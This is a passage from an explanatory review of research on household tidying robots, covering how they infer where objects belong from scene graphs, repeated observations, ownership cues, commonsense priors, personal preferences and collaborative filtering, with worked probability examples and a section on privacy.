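In tests of the *ConceptGraphs* system (2023), human judges accepted about 90 per cent of the relations as correct. In *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025), judges accepted 74 per cent of the objects and 67 per cent of the relations in graphs built from five viewpoints per room. ConceptGraphs did only slightly better on relations in that test, so the lower figure is probably due more to the test than to the method. The newer system had trouble with small or inconspicuous objects, which in a home would include keys and scissors.

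Even a correct arrangement leaves out exact positions and orientations, so a robot working from it could put every mug on the right shelf and still place the one its owner uses daily behind five others. Captions can also make it unclear which object is which. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three white mugs that a robot labels simply "mug". If they are in three different rooms, the robot may record them as a single mug that moves between the rooms.

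Designers also have to decide how finely to divide the furniture. *Hierarchical and Holistic Open-Vocabulary Functional 3D Scene Graphs for Indoor Spaces* (2026) records drawers and lids as parts of a larger object, and handles and knobs as the parts a person or robot operates. Each drawer can then count as a separate surface. If the whole cabinet were one surface, the robot would count the scissors as correctly placed in any drawer.

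### What is behind the cupboard doors

A robot should not record a closed drawer as empty just because its camera can't see inside. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes of a visit. The robot sees the object in its recorded place, looks there and doesn't see it, or has no view of the place. Only the first two change the robot's estimate of whether the object is still there.

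The robot could also guess what is in the drawer. In *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) measured how well people and AI models can guess where an item is kept from one photograph of a kitchen. They collected 100 pairs of an item and a photograph from 74 kitchens, and the participants marked where they kept the item. Most of the items were bottle openers, plastic food containers, painkillers and screwdrivers. The photographs showed about 19 drawers and cupboards on average, and a guess counted only if it picked the right one.

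| Who or what guessed | Correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Three people, separately | 38, 36 and 27 |
| NOAM, the researchers' method | 23 |
| GPT-4o, from the photograph | 8 |
| Random choice | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the photograph | 1 |

NOAM first finds the drawers and cupboards and describes each in words, such as a wide cabinet below the counter near the sink. A language model then chooses from the descriptions without seeing the photograph. The comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini is not quite fair, because those models had to give the coordinates of a box around the right cupboard, while NOAM and the people chose from cupboards that software had already outlined. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. The human scores are more informative, because people who have used kitchens all their lives did about six times better than chance but were still wrong about two times in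 three. Much of what decides where a household keeps its painkillers therefore does not show in a photograph of the closed cupboards.

Levi Richter and colleagues also built a larger set of 6,500 pairs from public kitchen photographs, for developing methods. Hired annotators guessed the answers, since nobody could ask the owners. NOAM's 28 per cent on a sample of that set therefore measures agreement with their guesses.

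A robot can learn more about where things are if it opens cupboards. *O-STaR* (Menon, Chenchani and colleagues, 2026) divides a home into exposed surfaces, open interiors such as shelves, and closed compartments. The robot guesses that a closed compartment is a drawer if the knob is near the middle of the front, and a hinged door if the knob is near one side. When a resident asks for an object, a language model names the three pieces of furniture most likely to hold it, and the robot gives these extra points before it starts searching. It adds points to a place if it finds the object there, and to all the places it has not yet checked if it doesn't. The points carry over to later searches. Whenever the robot looks into a place, it also updates the points for other objects that it has searched for before and that might be there.

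Menon and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated days in each of three households. The language model's first choice was right for 44 per cent of object types in one household but only 19 per cent in another. A robot that kept to the model's fixed ranking found the object within ten minutes in 69 per cent of searches, compared with 94 per cent for the full method. A robot that began with no expectations but learned in the same way reached 92 per cent. The commonsense guesses helped mainly early on. After 50 searches, the full method had succeeded in 65 to 71 per cent, and the robot without expectations in about 40 per cent.

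These points show where the robot has found an object, which is enough for fetching it. But a tidying robot needs to know where the object belongs, and where people leave things is only a partial guide to that.

### One mug and five visits to the scissors

Suppose the robot sees a mug on a desk. Someone may be drinking from it, may have forgotten it there, or may keep it there for pens. The robot often can't tell which from a single image, but it can from later visits. A mug in use will probably be gone by evening. A forgotten one stays where it is, perhaps for days. If the mug belongs on the desk, someone may take it away to wash it but will put it back.

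Repeated visits can provide strong evidence. Imagine a home with ten surfaces, where the robot wants to know whether the scissors belong in one particular drawer. It finds them there on four of five visits. If the scissors have no fixed place and are equally likely to be on any surface, the probability of this is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045

The 5 is there because the one absence could fall on any of the visits. If the scissors do belong in the drawer and are there 80 per cent of the time, the probability is

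5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.41

Each sighting of the scissors in the drawer multiplies the odds that they belong there by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and the absence multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The observations are therefore about 910 times more probable if the drawer is the scissors' place than if it is not.

This assumes the robot had chosen the drawer as the place to test before it started looking. If it noticed the drawer only because the scissors kept turning up there, it has to allow for the same coincidence on any of the ten surfaces. The probability of such a pattern without a fixed place then rises to 0.0045, and the ratio falls to about 91, which is still strong evidence. A robot that initially thought only one object in ten has a fixed place would now be 91 per cent confident that the scissors have one.

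The ratio depends heavily on what the robot assumes about objects that have no place of their own. Many homes have a drawer for odds and ends. If residents put half of all such objects in that drawer, scissors with no place of their own would be there on four of five visits with probability 0.16, and the ratio would fall from 910 to 2.6. The robot would then know where to look for the scissors but have hardly any evidence that anyone wants them there.

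A robot can also miss an object that is there. On real tables and shelves, Menon and colleagues' robot found the target in 8 of 15 searches when it looked straight at the furniture, and in 13 of 15 when it chose viewpoints that avoided the clutter. If the robot overlooks the scissors one time in five when they are in the drawer, failing to see them multiplies the odds by 0.39 instead of 0.22.

### Why five visits in one afternoon are not five visits

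The multiplication works only if the visits are independent. If the robot checks the drawer at two o'clock and again at three, it will probably find the scissors there both times because nobody has touched them.

Researchers describe this with models of persistence, which *PreSIST* (2026) defines as how long an object stays where the robot last saw it. The paper's model allows for missed detections and false alarms. In the simplest model, the chance that nobody has moved an object after time t is exp(−t/L), where L is its average stay. Suppose L is two days for the scissors. When someone moves them, they end up in the drawer 80 per cent of the time if they belong there, or on a random surface if they have no fixed place. The table shows how strongly another sighting in the drawer suggests that they belong there, assuming the robot makes no mistakes.

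| Time since the last sighting in the drawer | Chance they are there, no fixed place | Chance they are there, drawer is their place | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.981 | 0.996 | 1.015 |
| One day | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| One week | 0.13 | 0.81 | 6.3 |
| Long enough to be independent | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |

Four sightings an hour apart multiply the odds by about 8.4 in total, whereas four independent sightings multiply them by 4,096. But if the robot sees the scissors on the desk at two and back in the drawer at three, someone must have put them there, so the sighting in the drawer multiplies the odds by the full 8, even though only an hour has passed. A robot should therefore count how often people return an object rather than how often it has looked.

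Objects of the same kind differ in how long they stay in one place on average. HiPer, a system from Canh and colleagues, starts with the histories of objects that look similar and then adjusts its estimate for each object. In their example, two mugs both start with an expected stay of two days, but one remains in place and the other moves every second day. After daily observations, HiPer estimates a rising chance that the first mug will stay another day and a falling chance that the second will. A filter with one fixed rate makes the same prediction for both.

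Over 120 simulated series of visits, HiPer ranked an object that stayed higher than one that left about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a filter that used one rate for everything. On scans of 47 real indoor environments, the figures were 79 and 52 per cent. The gain on real scans came from learning from similar-looking objects. Learning from an object's own history made no difference there, partly because most places had too few repeat scans. HiPer also compares appearance directly because the standard labelling model gave the exact object type only about a third of the time in the researchers' data.

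An object does not necessarily belong where it has stayed for a long time. A mug that has fallen behind the sofa may stay there for months, while a favourite mug leaves its hook every morning. A robot that assumed objects belong wherever they stay put would learn to put mugs behind the sofa. A robot that learns from every object it sees can make the same mistake with any stray item, so some tests of tidying methods include deliberately misplaced objects.

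### Places that change with the time of day

Some objects have several proper places. In Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues' example, a mug moves each day from the cupboard to the countertop, then to the sink, and back to the cupboard. A robot that always visits at breakfast could find the mug on the countertop on 30 mornings out of 30 and conclude that it belongs there. Unlike the scissors, the mug has been moved between visits, but the robot has seen only one part of the cycle.

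Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues estimate the probability that an object is on a given surface and update it over time. One model estimates when the object will leave the surface, and another estimates when it will appear there. A record of past regularities, or a language model's guess if there is no record, helps decide which model to rely on. The robot relies on recent observations at first, then gradually shifts towards the regular pattern if it sees nothing new. The researchers observed a laboratory over three weeks, and their method predicted later object locations better than the methods they compared it with. Because the method treats each surface separately, it can give a mug a high probability of being on each of two surfaces at the same time, though the researchers found this rare.

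The time of day alone is a poor guide to a routine. Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, created five simulated households in a four-room flat with 108 objects. They asked 21 people when they did everyday activities and 23 people how they did them, then generated 60 days of object movements for each household. Their model used the time of day and the current position of every object, while a comparison method, FreMEn, relied mainly on regular patterns in time.

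| Objects that residents used in the next 30 minutes | Patel and Chernova's model | FreMEn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the right new place | 40.5% | 29.4% |
| Predicted a wrong new place | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| Predicted no move | 55.7% | 55.3% |

If breakfast was late, a robot using FreMEn could return the bowl to the cabinet at the usual hour while the resident was still eating. The newer model could learn that a bowl on the table goes to the sink next. But it did not record whether the bowl was clean, and Patel and Chernova point out that a bowl's place in the cabinet or the sink depends on this.

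The simulated routines were also simpler than real ones because each household did each activity in only one way. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) introduced a version of the data with more varied activities. Models did well on this version too, but not when researchers let the resident respond to the robot.

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested two such models with a simulated resident who could accept a robot's placement, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for moves that saved the resident work and lower scores for moves that were wrong or missing. On fixed recordings, the models scored 0.63 and 0.68. When a language model simulated the resident, they scored 0.22 and 0.002. The model that scored 0.002 created far more work than it saved, because each wrong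 placement changed the home and led to more wrong predictions.

Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, groups past movements into goals such as a cereal breakfast and learns the usual steps for each. It also learns which of its placements the resident tends to reverse. With the same simulated resident, it saved a net 18 per cent of the resident's moves and disturbed another 12 per cent, for a score of 0.39. A robot that knew every future move scored 0.62. Nobody has shown that real residents react as the language model did, but the collapse also occurred with a simpler scripted resident, so it doesn't depend on using a language model.

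The experiment exposes a problem for any robot that learns from an arrangement it helps to create. If the robot puts the mug on the wrong shelf and nobody objects, it finds the mug there on its next visit, which seems to confirm that the mug belongs there. Patel and Chernova tried leaving the robot's rejected moves out of the training data, but the net share of moves saved with the scripted resident fell by 14 percentage points. They suspect that the filtered record no longer resembled the home the robot was working in. A tidying robot may do better to keep every move in the record and note who made it.

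### Whose things they are

An arrangement shows which surface an object is on but not who owns it. In a shared flat, where an object belongs can depend on its owner, so two identical jars of peanut butter may belong on different shelves. Robots have learned about ownership by watching people and by being corrected.

In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) built a robot that recognises the same people and objects across many sightings and logs who did what with which object, where and when. When someone asks it to find Simba's backpack, a language model reads the relevant entries and decides whether the object has one owner, is shared, or has no clear owner. Drinking from a mug is treated as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and standing near it as weak evidence. The robot doesn't save the answer as a fixed label, so its estimate can change when the mug gets a new owner. It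 also chooses where to watch, favouring rooms where people often use things or where its information is old.

Huber and colleagues tested the reasoning on an invented log of one day in an office. The system answered all the ownership questions correctly, but only 33 per cent without the logged interactions. They also tested it on three hours of sitcom footage, which was harder because the system had to recognise people and objects for itself. It answered 84 per cent of 30 ownership questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers swapped half the identities. In a real office, the robot reached the right place in at least nine of ten runs on each of five tasks.

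The office had few people and objects. Use is also only a rough sign of ownership. A parent may handle a child's lunchbox more than the child does, and a flatmate who does all the washing-up touches everyone's mugs. The system can answer "shared" or "unknown" when the evidence is mixed, but in these cases the evidence may clearly favour the wrong person.

A robot can also learn from being corrected. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a robot that picks up a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this, the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it shouldn't pick it up, and that ownership is the reason. The paper's system therefore keeps a probability for each possible owner of each object, a list of what it may do with particular objects, and general rules such as not throwing away anything that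 someone owns.

If the robot knows such a rule, it can infer an owner from a bare prohibition. By Bayes' rule,

P(Casey owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot gives Casey a 30 per cent chance of owning a box and Alex an independent 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent. Someone then forbids the robot to throw the box away. If ownership is the only possible reason, the chance that it is Casey's rises to 0.30/0.44, or 68 per cent, and the chance that it is Alex's rises to 45 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because Casey and Alex may own the box together.

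Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three possible owners. When told to throw away every block it was allowed to, the system made an average of 6.3 mistakes while learning the rules, compared with 15 for a system that assumed everything was allowed. When it had permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain information about owners, the rules it learned were still correct 76 per cent of the time. The task was easier than it would be in a home, because blocks with the same owner lay close together.

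The researchers also demonstrated the system on a real robot. One person stopped the robot from throwing away an object by saying it was his, and the robot then refused another person's request to discard it. When the second person claimed to be the only owner, the robot threw the object away. A household robot would need some way to weigh such claims against what it has seen, and the log of interactions in Huber and colleagues' system could provide one.

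### What a lasting record reveals

The more detail a robot records about where things are, the more the record reveals about the people in the home. A list of objects and surfaces shows which drawer holds the painkillers. Adding times shows when people get up, go out and take their medicine, and adding names shows who does these things. The robot can learn all this without filming anyone. In one of Patel and Chernova's simulated households, the 2022 model could predict a towel's movement because the resident showered at regular times, and anyone who read the towel's record could work out when the resident was in the shower.

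Levi Richter and colleagues say that photographs of homes often contain personal details that are hard to anonymise. They asked participants to leave out anything sensitive and then checked every picture by hand, which would be impractical for a robot that takes pictures all day.

Huber and colleagues store embeddings and text instead of images. Each observation takes up only 11 kilobytes, but the record isn't anonymous, because embeddings can be used to identify the same person again. The researchers obtained consent from everyone involved and recommend that robots in shared spaces collect only the data they need, limit who can see it, and have rules for how long to keep it. Storage costs will not force anyone to delete the data, since a year's record at one observation a minute for 16 hours a day would take up less than 4 gigabytes.

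If the robot or a computer in the home does all the processing, the record stays away from outside companies. This seems feasible, since Huber and colleagues ran their language model on a single graphics card. Sending text instead of images to an outside server protects residents less than local processing does. Menon and colleagues' system sends questions to a language model on an outside server about where an object is likely to be, and in a real home these questions would disclose the furniture and what the residents were looking for.

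But local processing doesn't protect residents from one another. One resident could ask the robot when another came home or who had been using the spare room. Guests and children may be recorded without having agreed to it, and someone who steals the robot may also get the record.

Deleting old observations limits what such people can find, but it doesn't undo what the robot has learned from them. If the robot erases the images but keeps its points for each drawer, the points still show where the painkillers are. A model trained on the old observations may also retain the routine. Deletion makes it harder to tell intended places from temporary ones, because the robot needs to see objects return over weeks, and a household may bring out its Christmas decorations only once a year.

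A household could instead limit what the robot records. To learn where the scissors belong, the robot needs only a count of how often they return to each surface and the time it last saw them, without anyone's name. The robot couldn't tell from that record when a mug should be in the sink or which flatmate owns the peanut butter, but it could ask.

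## What homes have in common and where they differ

On its first day in a home, a robot has no past arrangements to learn from and has never seen anyone there put anything back. It can still expect the toothbrush to be in the bathroom and the saucepans in the kitchen, because most homes keep them there. This commonsense prior is more useful the more people agree about where things belong. In 2022, two groups of researchers built simulated robots that had to tidy homes using little more than this prior.

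### What 372 people called the right place

Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues created *Housekeep* (2022), a test in which a robot has to tidy a simulated house without instructions. To decide what counted as tidy, they recruited 372 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's surfaces into three groups: where the object belongs in a clean house, where people leave it in a messy one, and where it would hardly ever be. The researchers told people to assume that plates were clean and fruit was fresh, since a dirty plate might well belong in the sink.

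Ten people judged where each of 268 kinds of object belonged in each of 17 kinds of room. A surface counted as correct if at least six of the ten chose it. The houses had 128 combinations of room and surface, such as "kitchen counter", and for about 70 per cent of objects, fewer than 20 of these were correct. A robot given these shared judgements can therefore rule out most of the house, but may still have a dozen or more places to choose from.

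Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was "fair to moderate" (roughly 0.2 to 0.6 on the usual scale) for about 90 per cent of the data, even after the researchers had excluded the two most discordant of every ten answers. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which one household keeps in a cabinet and another on the counter.

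The researchers consider these judgements a high-quality standard for testing, but one of their results shows the limits of a majority vote. When they gave a simulated robot the correct answers and a complete map, it put every object in a place most people had approved. On average, only 65 per cent of the people asked had called the chosen place correct, so about one in three would disagree with even a robot that tidied perfectly by this standard.

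### Ranking places with a language model

Without the answers, the robot relied on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by late-2026 standards. It scored each possible place in two steps:

P(room, surface | object) = P(room | object) × P(surface | object, room)

If the robot gives peanut butter a 0.8 chance of belonging in the kitchen, and a 0.5 chance of belonging in the top cabinet if it is in the kitchen, the top cabinet scores 0.4, the product of the two. These chances came from embeddings that RoBERTa produced from phrases naming objects and places. A small network, trained on some of the human judgements, then adjusted the embeddings to bring objects close to the places people preferred for them. If an object's current surface scored below a threshold, the robot treated the object as misplaced and moved it to the best place found so far.

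Without this training, RoBERTa ranked surfaces slightly worse than a random order did, scoring 0.42 against 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had it complete a sentence about where people usually put an object in a given room, and it favoured chairs and carpets. With training, it scored 0.81, even for kinds of object that were not in the training data. It was much worse at choosing the room, scoring 0.65 against 0.59 for a random order.

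The main measure of the robot's work was object success, the share of objects that ended up in a correct place, counting only those that started out misplaced or that the robot picked up.

| What the robot had to work with | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers, but no map | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa's ranking and a complete map | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa's ranking, but no map | 0.30 | 0.23 |

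Poor ranking hurt the robot's results more than having to explore did. The robot got every object right in only about 1 per cent of runs, even though the simulator identified each object for it and let it pick things up by pointing at them. In about a quarter of the runs in one large house, the robot found all the misplaced objects but moved nothing. In other runs there, it moved objects that were already in a correct place. A resident would probably mind this more than inaction, because it would leave the home less tidy than before.

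### Spotting what is out of place

*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) based its commonsense prior about where objects belong on furnished rooms instead of people's opinions. The researchers used simulated homes where designers had put every object somewhere sensible, and treated those places as correct. To make a mess, the researchers moved some objects to random locations and dropped or pushed them.

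Their robot looked for misplaced objects in two ways. It checked the camera image, and it also described each object's surroundings in sentences, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa", and used a language model to check whether the arrangement was normal. The table gives average precision out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more of the misplaced objects with fewer false alarms.

| Information used | Average precision for misplaced objects |
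|---|---|
| Sentences alone | 17 |
| Camera image alone | 37 |
| Both | 39 |
| Sentences written from the simulator's exact records | 85 |

The large gap between the first and last rows shows that the robot mostly struggled to recognise and locate objects. Once it knew what was where, a few sentences were usually enough to spot the ones out of place. But a random shove leaves objects in stranger places than people do. A mug left on a desk is much harder to judge, because many people keep mugs there. Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that their messes may not resemble real ones.

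To choose a new place, the robot compared the object and the current room with a stored network of objects from five other houses. The network recorded each object's appearance as well as its type, so in principle the robot could learn that tall lamps stand on the floor and short ones on bedside tables. Human judges comparing two placements of the same object preferred the robot's choice to the messy position 92 per cent of the time, and to the designers' original position 34 per cent of the time. A robot that placed objects as well as the designers would score about 50 per cent on the second comparison.

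The most informative comparison was with a robot that always put each kind of object on its most common surface. The judges preferred Sarch and colleagues' method only 54 per cent of the time, so a simple list of the most common places is hard to beat in a home the robot has never seen.

### What has replaced these systems

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, because a language model no longer needs to be trained on thousands of judgements to make reasonable guesses about storage. Levi Richter and colleagues built NOAM, a method that guesses which cupboard holds an item by prompting a general model such as GPT-4. They report that its results approach those of people.

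Tests have changed too. *RoboTidy* (2025) uses photorealistic homes and scores a robot's movements as well as its decisions, while in Kant and colleagues' older test the robot picked things up by pointing. Researchers still use the older test; *DSADF* (2025), for example, used a single-room version to compare agents built on large AI models.

The larger change is that newer methods try to match a particular resident's choices. On the PARSEC benchmark, Collin and Ayub's method placed objects with 61 per cent accuracy in kinds of environment absent from the training data, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier method that relied on a language model throughout. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2022 scores, because the robot now has to find the one surface the resident chose instead of any surface that most people would accept.

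### Four reasons for putting something somewhere

Suppose six in ten homes keep mugs in a cupboard and the other four keep them by the kettle. A robot that always puts mugs in the cupboard will be right 60 per cent of the time overall, but wrong every time in the homes that keep them by the kettle. The robot can't tell which kind of home it is in until it has watched the household or compared it with similar ones.

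Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, studied how people organise their kitchens because robotics research took place mainly in laboratories and neglected real users. They released an open dataset of real kitchens and tried using it to decide where objects should be returned. Unlike a majority vote, which mixes the choices of many people, such data can show which choices go together in one household.

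Fashae and colleagues had 63 participants arrange objects in pictures of rooms. To explain differences in the arrangements, they proposed four reasons for people's choices and wrote a scoring function for each, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Reason | An arrangement scores higher when | Odds of greater satisfaction multiply by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | each object is close to a preferred spot, estimated from earlier placements | 3.01 | < 0.001 |
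| Habitual convenience | the objects people use most are on the surfaces that are easiest to reach | 1.90 | 0.010 |
| Semantic coherence | related objects are close together and unrelated ones are apart | 3.10 | 0.002 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | a language model judges that each object suits its surface | 1.62 | 0.102 |

The convenience score subtracts the squared difference between how often people use an object and how easy its surface is to reach, averaged over all objects. Suppose a daily mug has a use of 1 and a serving dish has a use of 0.1. On an easy-to-reach shelf rated 0.9, the mug's penalty is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, while the serving dish's is (0.1 − 0.9)², or 0.64. The score is therefore lower when rarely used things are on easy-to-reach shelves, even if those shelves would otherwise be empty. This penalty makes less sense in a half-empty kitchen than in a crowded one.

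To check whether the four reasons were distinct, the researchers analysed how participants' ratings of twelve statements varied together. The ratings formed four groups that largely matched the reasons and accounted for 61 per cent of the variation. But the groups overlapped. One statement about habit also fitted with the spatial ones, and one about common sense fitted both groups about equally well. Keeping mugs by the kettle, for example, can be both a habit and a sensible use of space.

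The last two columns of the table show how the ratings related to satisfaction. When a participant's rating for spatial practicality was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a higher satisfaction level roughly tripled. Common sense had no statistically significant effect. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people use common sense to rule out unsafe or absurd places and the other reasons to choose among the rest. Because participants gave all their ratings after arranging the objects, people who liked the result may also have been more willing to agree that they had a clear spot in mind for everything.

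Participants differed widely in where they put things. Fashae and colleagues compared every pair of arrangements using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of placements two people share by the total number of distinct placements they made. The average was 0.27 overall, 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. With ten objects per room, two people typically agreed on about five in the kitchen and fewer than four in the living room. Kitchens have firmer conventions, whereas a living room object such as a magazine could reasonably go on any of several tables.

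### How closely a planner matched four people

The researchers then built a planner that adds up the four scores, weighting each according to a participant's questionnaire answers. It tries many sequences of placements and keeps the arrangement with the highest total. They tested it on four participants chosen because their weights differed.

| Participant's strongest reason | Room | Objects placed as the participant did |
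|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence | Kitchen | 9 of 10 |
| Habitual convenience | Kitchen | 8 of 10 |
| Spatial practicality | Living room | 6 of 10 |
| All four equal | Living room | 4 of 10 |

In the kitchen, the planner predicted participants clearly better than they would have predicted each other. In the living room, it did only slightly better for one person and about the same for the other. But the planner had taken the preferred spots, the ease of reaching each surface and the links between objects from an earlier task with the same rooms. Fashae and colleagues did not test it with another participant's weights, so their results don't show how much the personal weights contributed.

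For both living-room participants, the planner put a cushion in a decorative bowl, though both people had put it on the sofa. Presumably the other three scores outweighed the one for common sense, which made up a quarter or less of the total. In one kitchen, the planner made the opposite error. It followed the usual pattern and put the potatoes on a rack, but the participant kept them in the fridge.

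### When to personalise

A robot could rely on common sense about where things usually go for some objects, and on what it knows about the resident for others. PerSim, the method in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, does this when searching for objects. It makes one estimate of which room an object is in from how often the object appears in each room across homes, and another from the resident's personality.

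To decide how much weight to give each, PerSim uses a rigidity score, ρ. The researchers asked 200 people to rate how fixed the place of each of 15 objects was, from 1 for random to 5 for fixed, and averaged the answers. Toothbrushes, washing-up liquid, pillows and blankets scored at least 4.3. Objects that wander more, such as phones and water bottles, scored 3.8 or less. PerSim combines the two estimates as

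P = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_general, where α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8)

The weight α stays between 0 and 1. An object with a rigidity of 4.05 is halfway between the thresholds, so α is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, and the two estimates count equally. If the general estimate gives the object a 70 per cent chance of being in the kitchen and the personal estimate gives 30 per cent, PerSim uses 50 per cent. It uses only the general estimate for a toothbrush and only the personal estimate, which is based on personality, for a phone.

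The researchers tested the estimates in simulated homes. Search cost in the table combines the number of rooms the robot visits with the number of objects it checks without success in the right room.

| | Most fixed objects | In between | Least fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right room, general estimate | 78.4% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| Right room, personal estimate | 78.0% | 54.3% | 61.0% |
| Change in search cost, personal estimate alone | −4.1% | −5.5% | −11.6% |
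| Change in search cost, PerSim's mixture | −3.7% | −6.4% | −12.0% |

Accounting for personality helped most with objects whose places were least fixed, as the researchers had predicted. Mixing the personal and general estimates added little. Across all objects, the mixture reduced search cost by 7.8 per cent compared with the general estimate, while the personal estimate alone reduced it by 7.3 per cent.

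The same 200 people also compared the two estimates without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the personal one 28.4 per cent of the time for the most fixed objects and 36.3 per cent for the least fixed. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005) and supports personalising more for objects that move around more. But people still chose the general estimate nearly two times in three for the least fixed objects. The researchers reply that they claim only that the benefit of personalising grows as objects become less fixed, not that the personal estimate is better overall.

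The simulated results look better than these human judgements partly because of how the researchers made the data. PerSim used participants' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire and their own reports of where they kept the 15 objects, without observing their homes. The researchers trained a language model on these answers, then used it to generate two weeks of object movements for each of 16 invented personalities in five simulated homes. People rated the plausibility of samples of these movements at 3.85 out of 5, above the required 3.5 (p < 10⁻⁶). But a predictor given the personality was likely to do better on these movements, because the language model had used personality to generate them.

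A more independent test compared predictions with the rooms that participants had reported. Predictions based on each person's exact personality scores were right 61.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for predictions based on the closest of the 16 invented personalities. This improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but too small for a resident to notice.

A further problem for a tidying robot is that the rigidity score measures whether an object stays in one place, not whether different households keep it in the same place. A resident who always keeps painkillers in one drawer would give them a 5, and so might a neighbour who always keeps them in a bathroom cabinet. At that score, PerSim would ignore the individual and use the general estimate, even though the household's own habit is the best guide. A better rule would measure stability within a home and agreement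 between homes separately. The robot could then use the commonsense prior for toothbrushes, which nearly everyone keeps in the same room, and past arrangements for painkillers.

### When common sense overrules the resident

A robot that relies too heavily on the commonsense prior will keep undoing things that residents have done on purpose. One of Fashae and colleagues' participants preferred to keep spice jars in a drawer because of height, though many people would expect them in a cupboard. A robot that moved the jars to the cupboard every evening would make them harder to reach. Kant and colleagues' robot could not learn from such a conflict, because its score for spice jars in a drawer would stay the same however often the resident put them back.

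A resident can override a robot's prior expectations about where things belong by telling it they are wrong. Sarch and colleagues tested this with alarm clocks, which their robot had learned to accept on desks. After they trained it further on a sentence saying that alarm clocks on desks were out of place, its confidence that clocks on three desks were out of place rose from about 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The same procedure should also be able to teach the robot to accept an unusual arrangement, but the resident first has to notice the problem and explain it.

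The robot could also learn from what the resident does. Suppose that only one resident in 100 wants potatoes kept in the fridge. Suppose also that the robot will find them there on 90 per cent of visits if this resident wants them there, but on only 5 per cent if they belong on the rack. Each time the robot moves the potatoes to the rack and then finds them back in the fridge, the odds that the resident wants them there rise by a factor of 0.9/0.05, or 18.

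The first sighting again raises the probability from 1 to 15 per cent, so the robot moves the potatoes to the rack. When it finds them back in the fridge, the probability rises to 77 per cent, so it leaves them there. If the robot initially assumed that only one home in 10,000 keeps potatoes in the fridge, it would move them three times before stopping. If the resident gives up after the first move, the robot never gets the evidence of the second sighting.

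## Learning a household's habits by comparing it with others

A robot that finds potatoes in the fridge has learned only where this resident keeps potatoes. If it also knows how other homes are arranged, it may be able to predict where the resident keeps other things. For example, if people who refrigerate potatoes also tend to refrigerate bread, the robot can guess where this resident wants the bread before it has seen any.

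Film and shopping websites make recommendations this way, using a method called collaborative filtering. If someone liked three films, the site finds people who liked the same three and recommends other films they enjoyed. The method needs no information about why anyone liked them. *Robot, Organize my Shelves!*, by Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, applied it to putting away toys and groceries in 2015, and a longer journal version followed in 2016.

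### A table of pairs and people

Abdo and colleagues use a table with a row for each pair of objects and a column for each person. A cell contains 1 if the person wants the two objects on the same shelf and 0 if the person wants them apart. A film site keeps a similar table of films and viewers, with a rating in each cell that a viewer has filled in. The robot's table uses pairs of objects rather than shelves because the top-left shelf in one pantry has no counterpart in another.

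The robot can fill in part of a new resident's column by looking at the shelves. If bread and peanut butter share a shelf, that pair gets a 1, and if the jam is elsewhere, bread and jam get a 0. One look can provide many ratings, since 15 groceries form 105 pairs. Some of the zeros will be misleading, though. The resident may have put the jam elsewhere only because the bread shelf was full.

Abdo and colleagues predict the empty cells using matrix factorisation, which summarises the table with a short list of numbers for each row and each column. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain the idea with films in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. One number in a film's list might measure how quirky the film is, and the matching number in a viewer's list would measure how much that viewer likes quirky films. A computer works out these numbers from the ratings, and some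 of them have no obvious meaning.

For shelves, the formula is

predicted rating = μ + b_pair + b_person + s · t

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The term b_pair is positive for pairs that people usually keep together, such as salt and pepper, and negative for pairs such as sugar and tuna. The term b_person is positive for people who tend to put many things together, perhaps because they have few shelves. Each pair has a list of three numbers, s, and each person has a list of three numbers, t. To compute s · t, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results.

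The computer chooses the values that give the smallest total, over all known ratings, of

(rating − prediction)² + (λ/2) × (b_pair² + b_person² + |s|² + |t|²)

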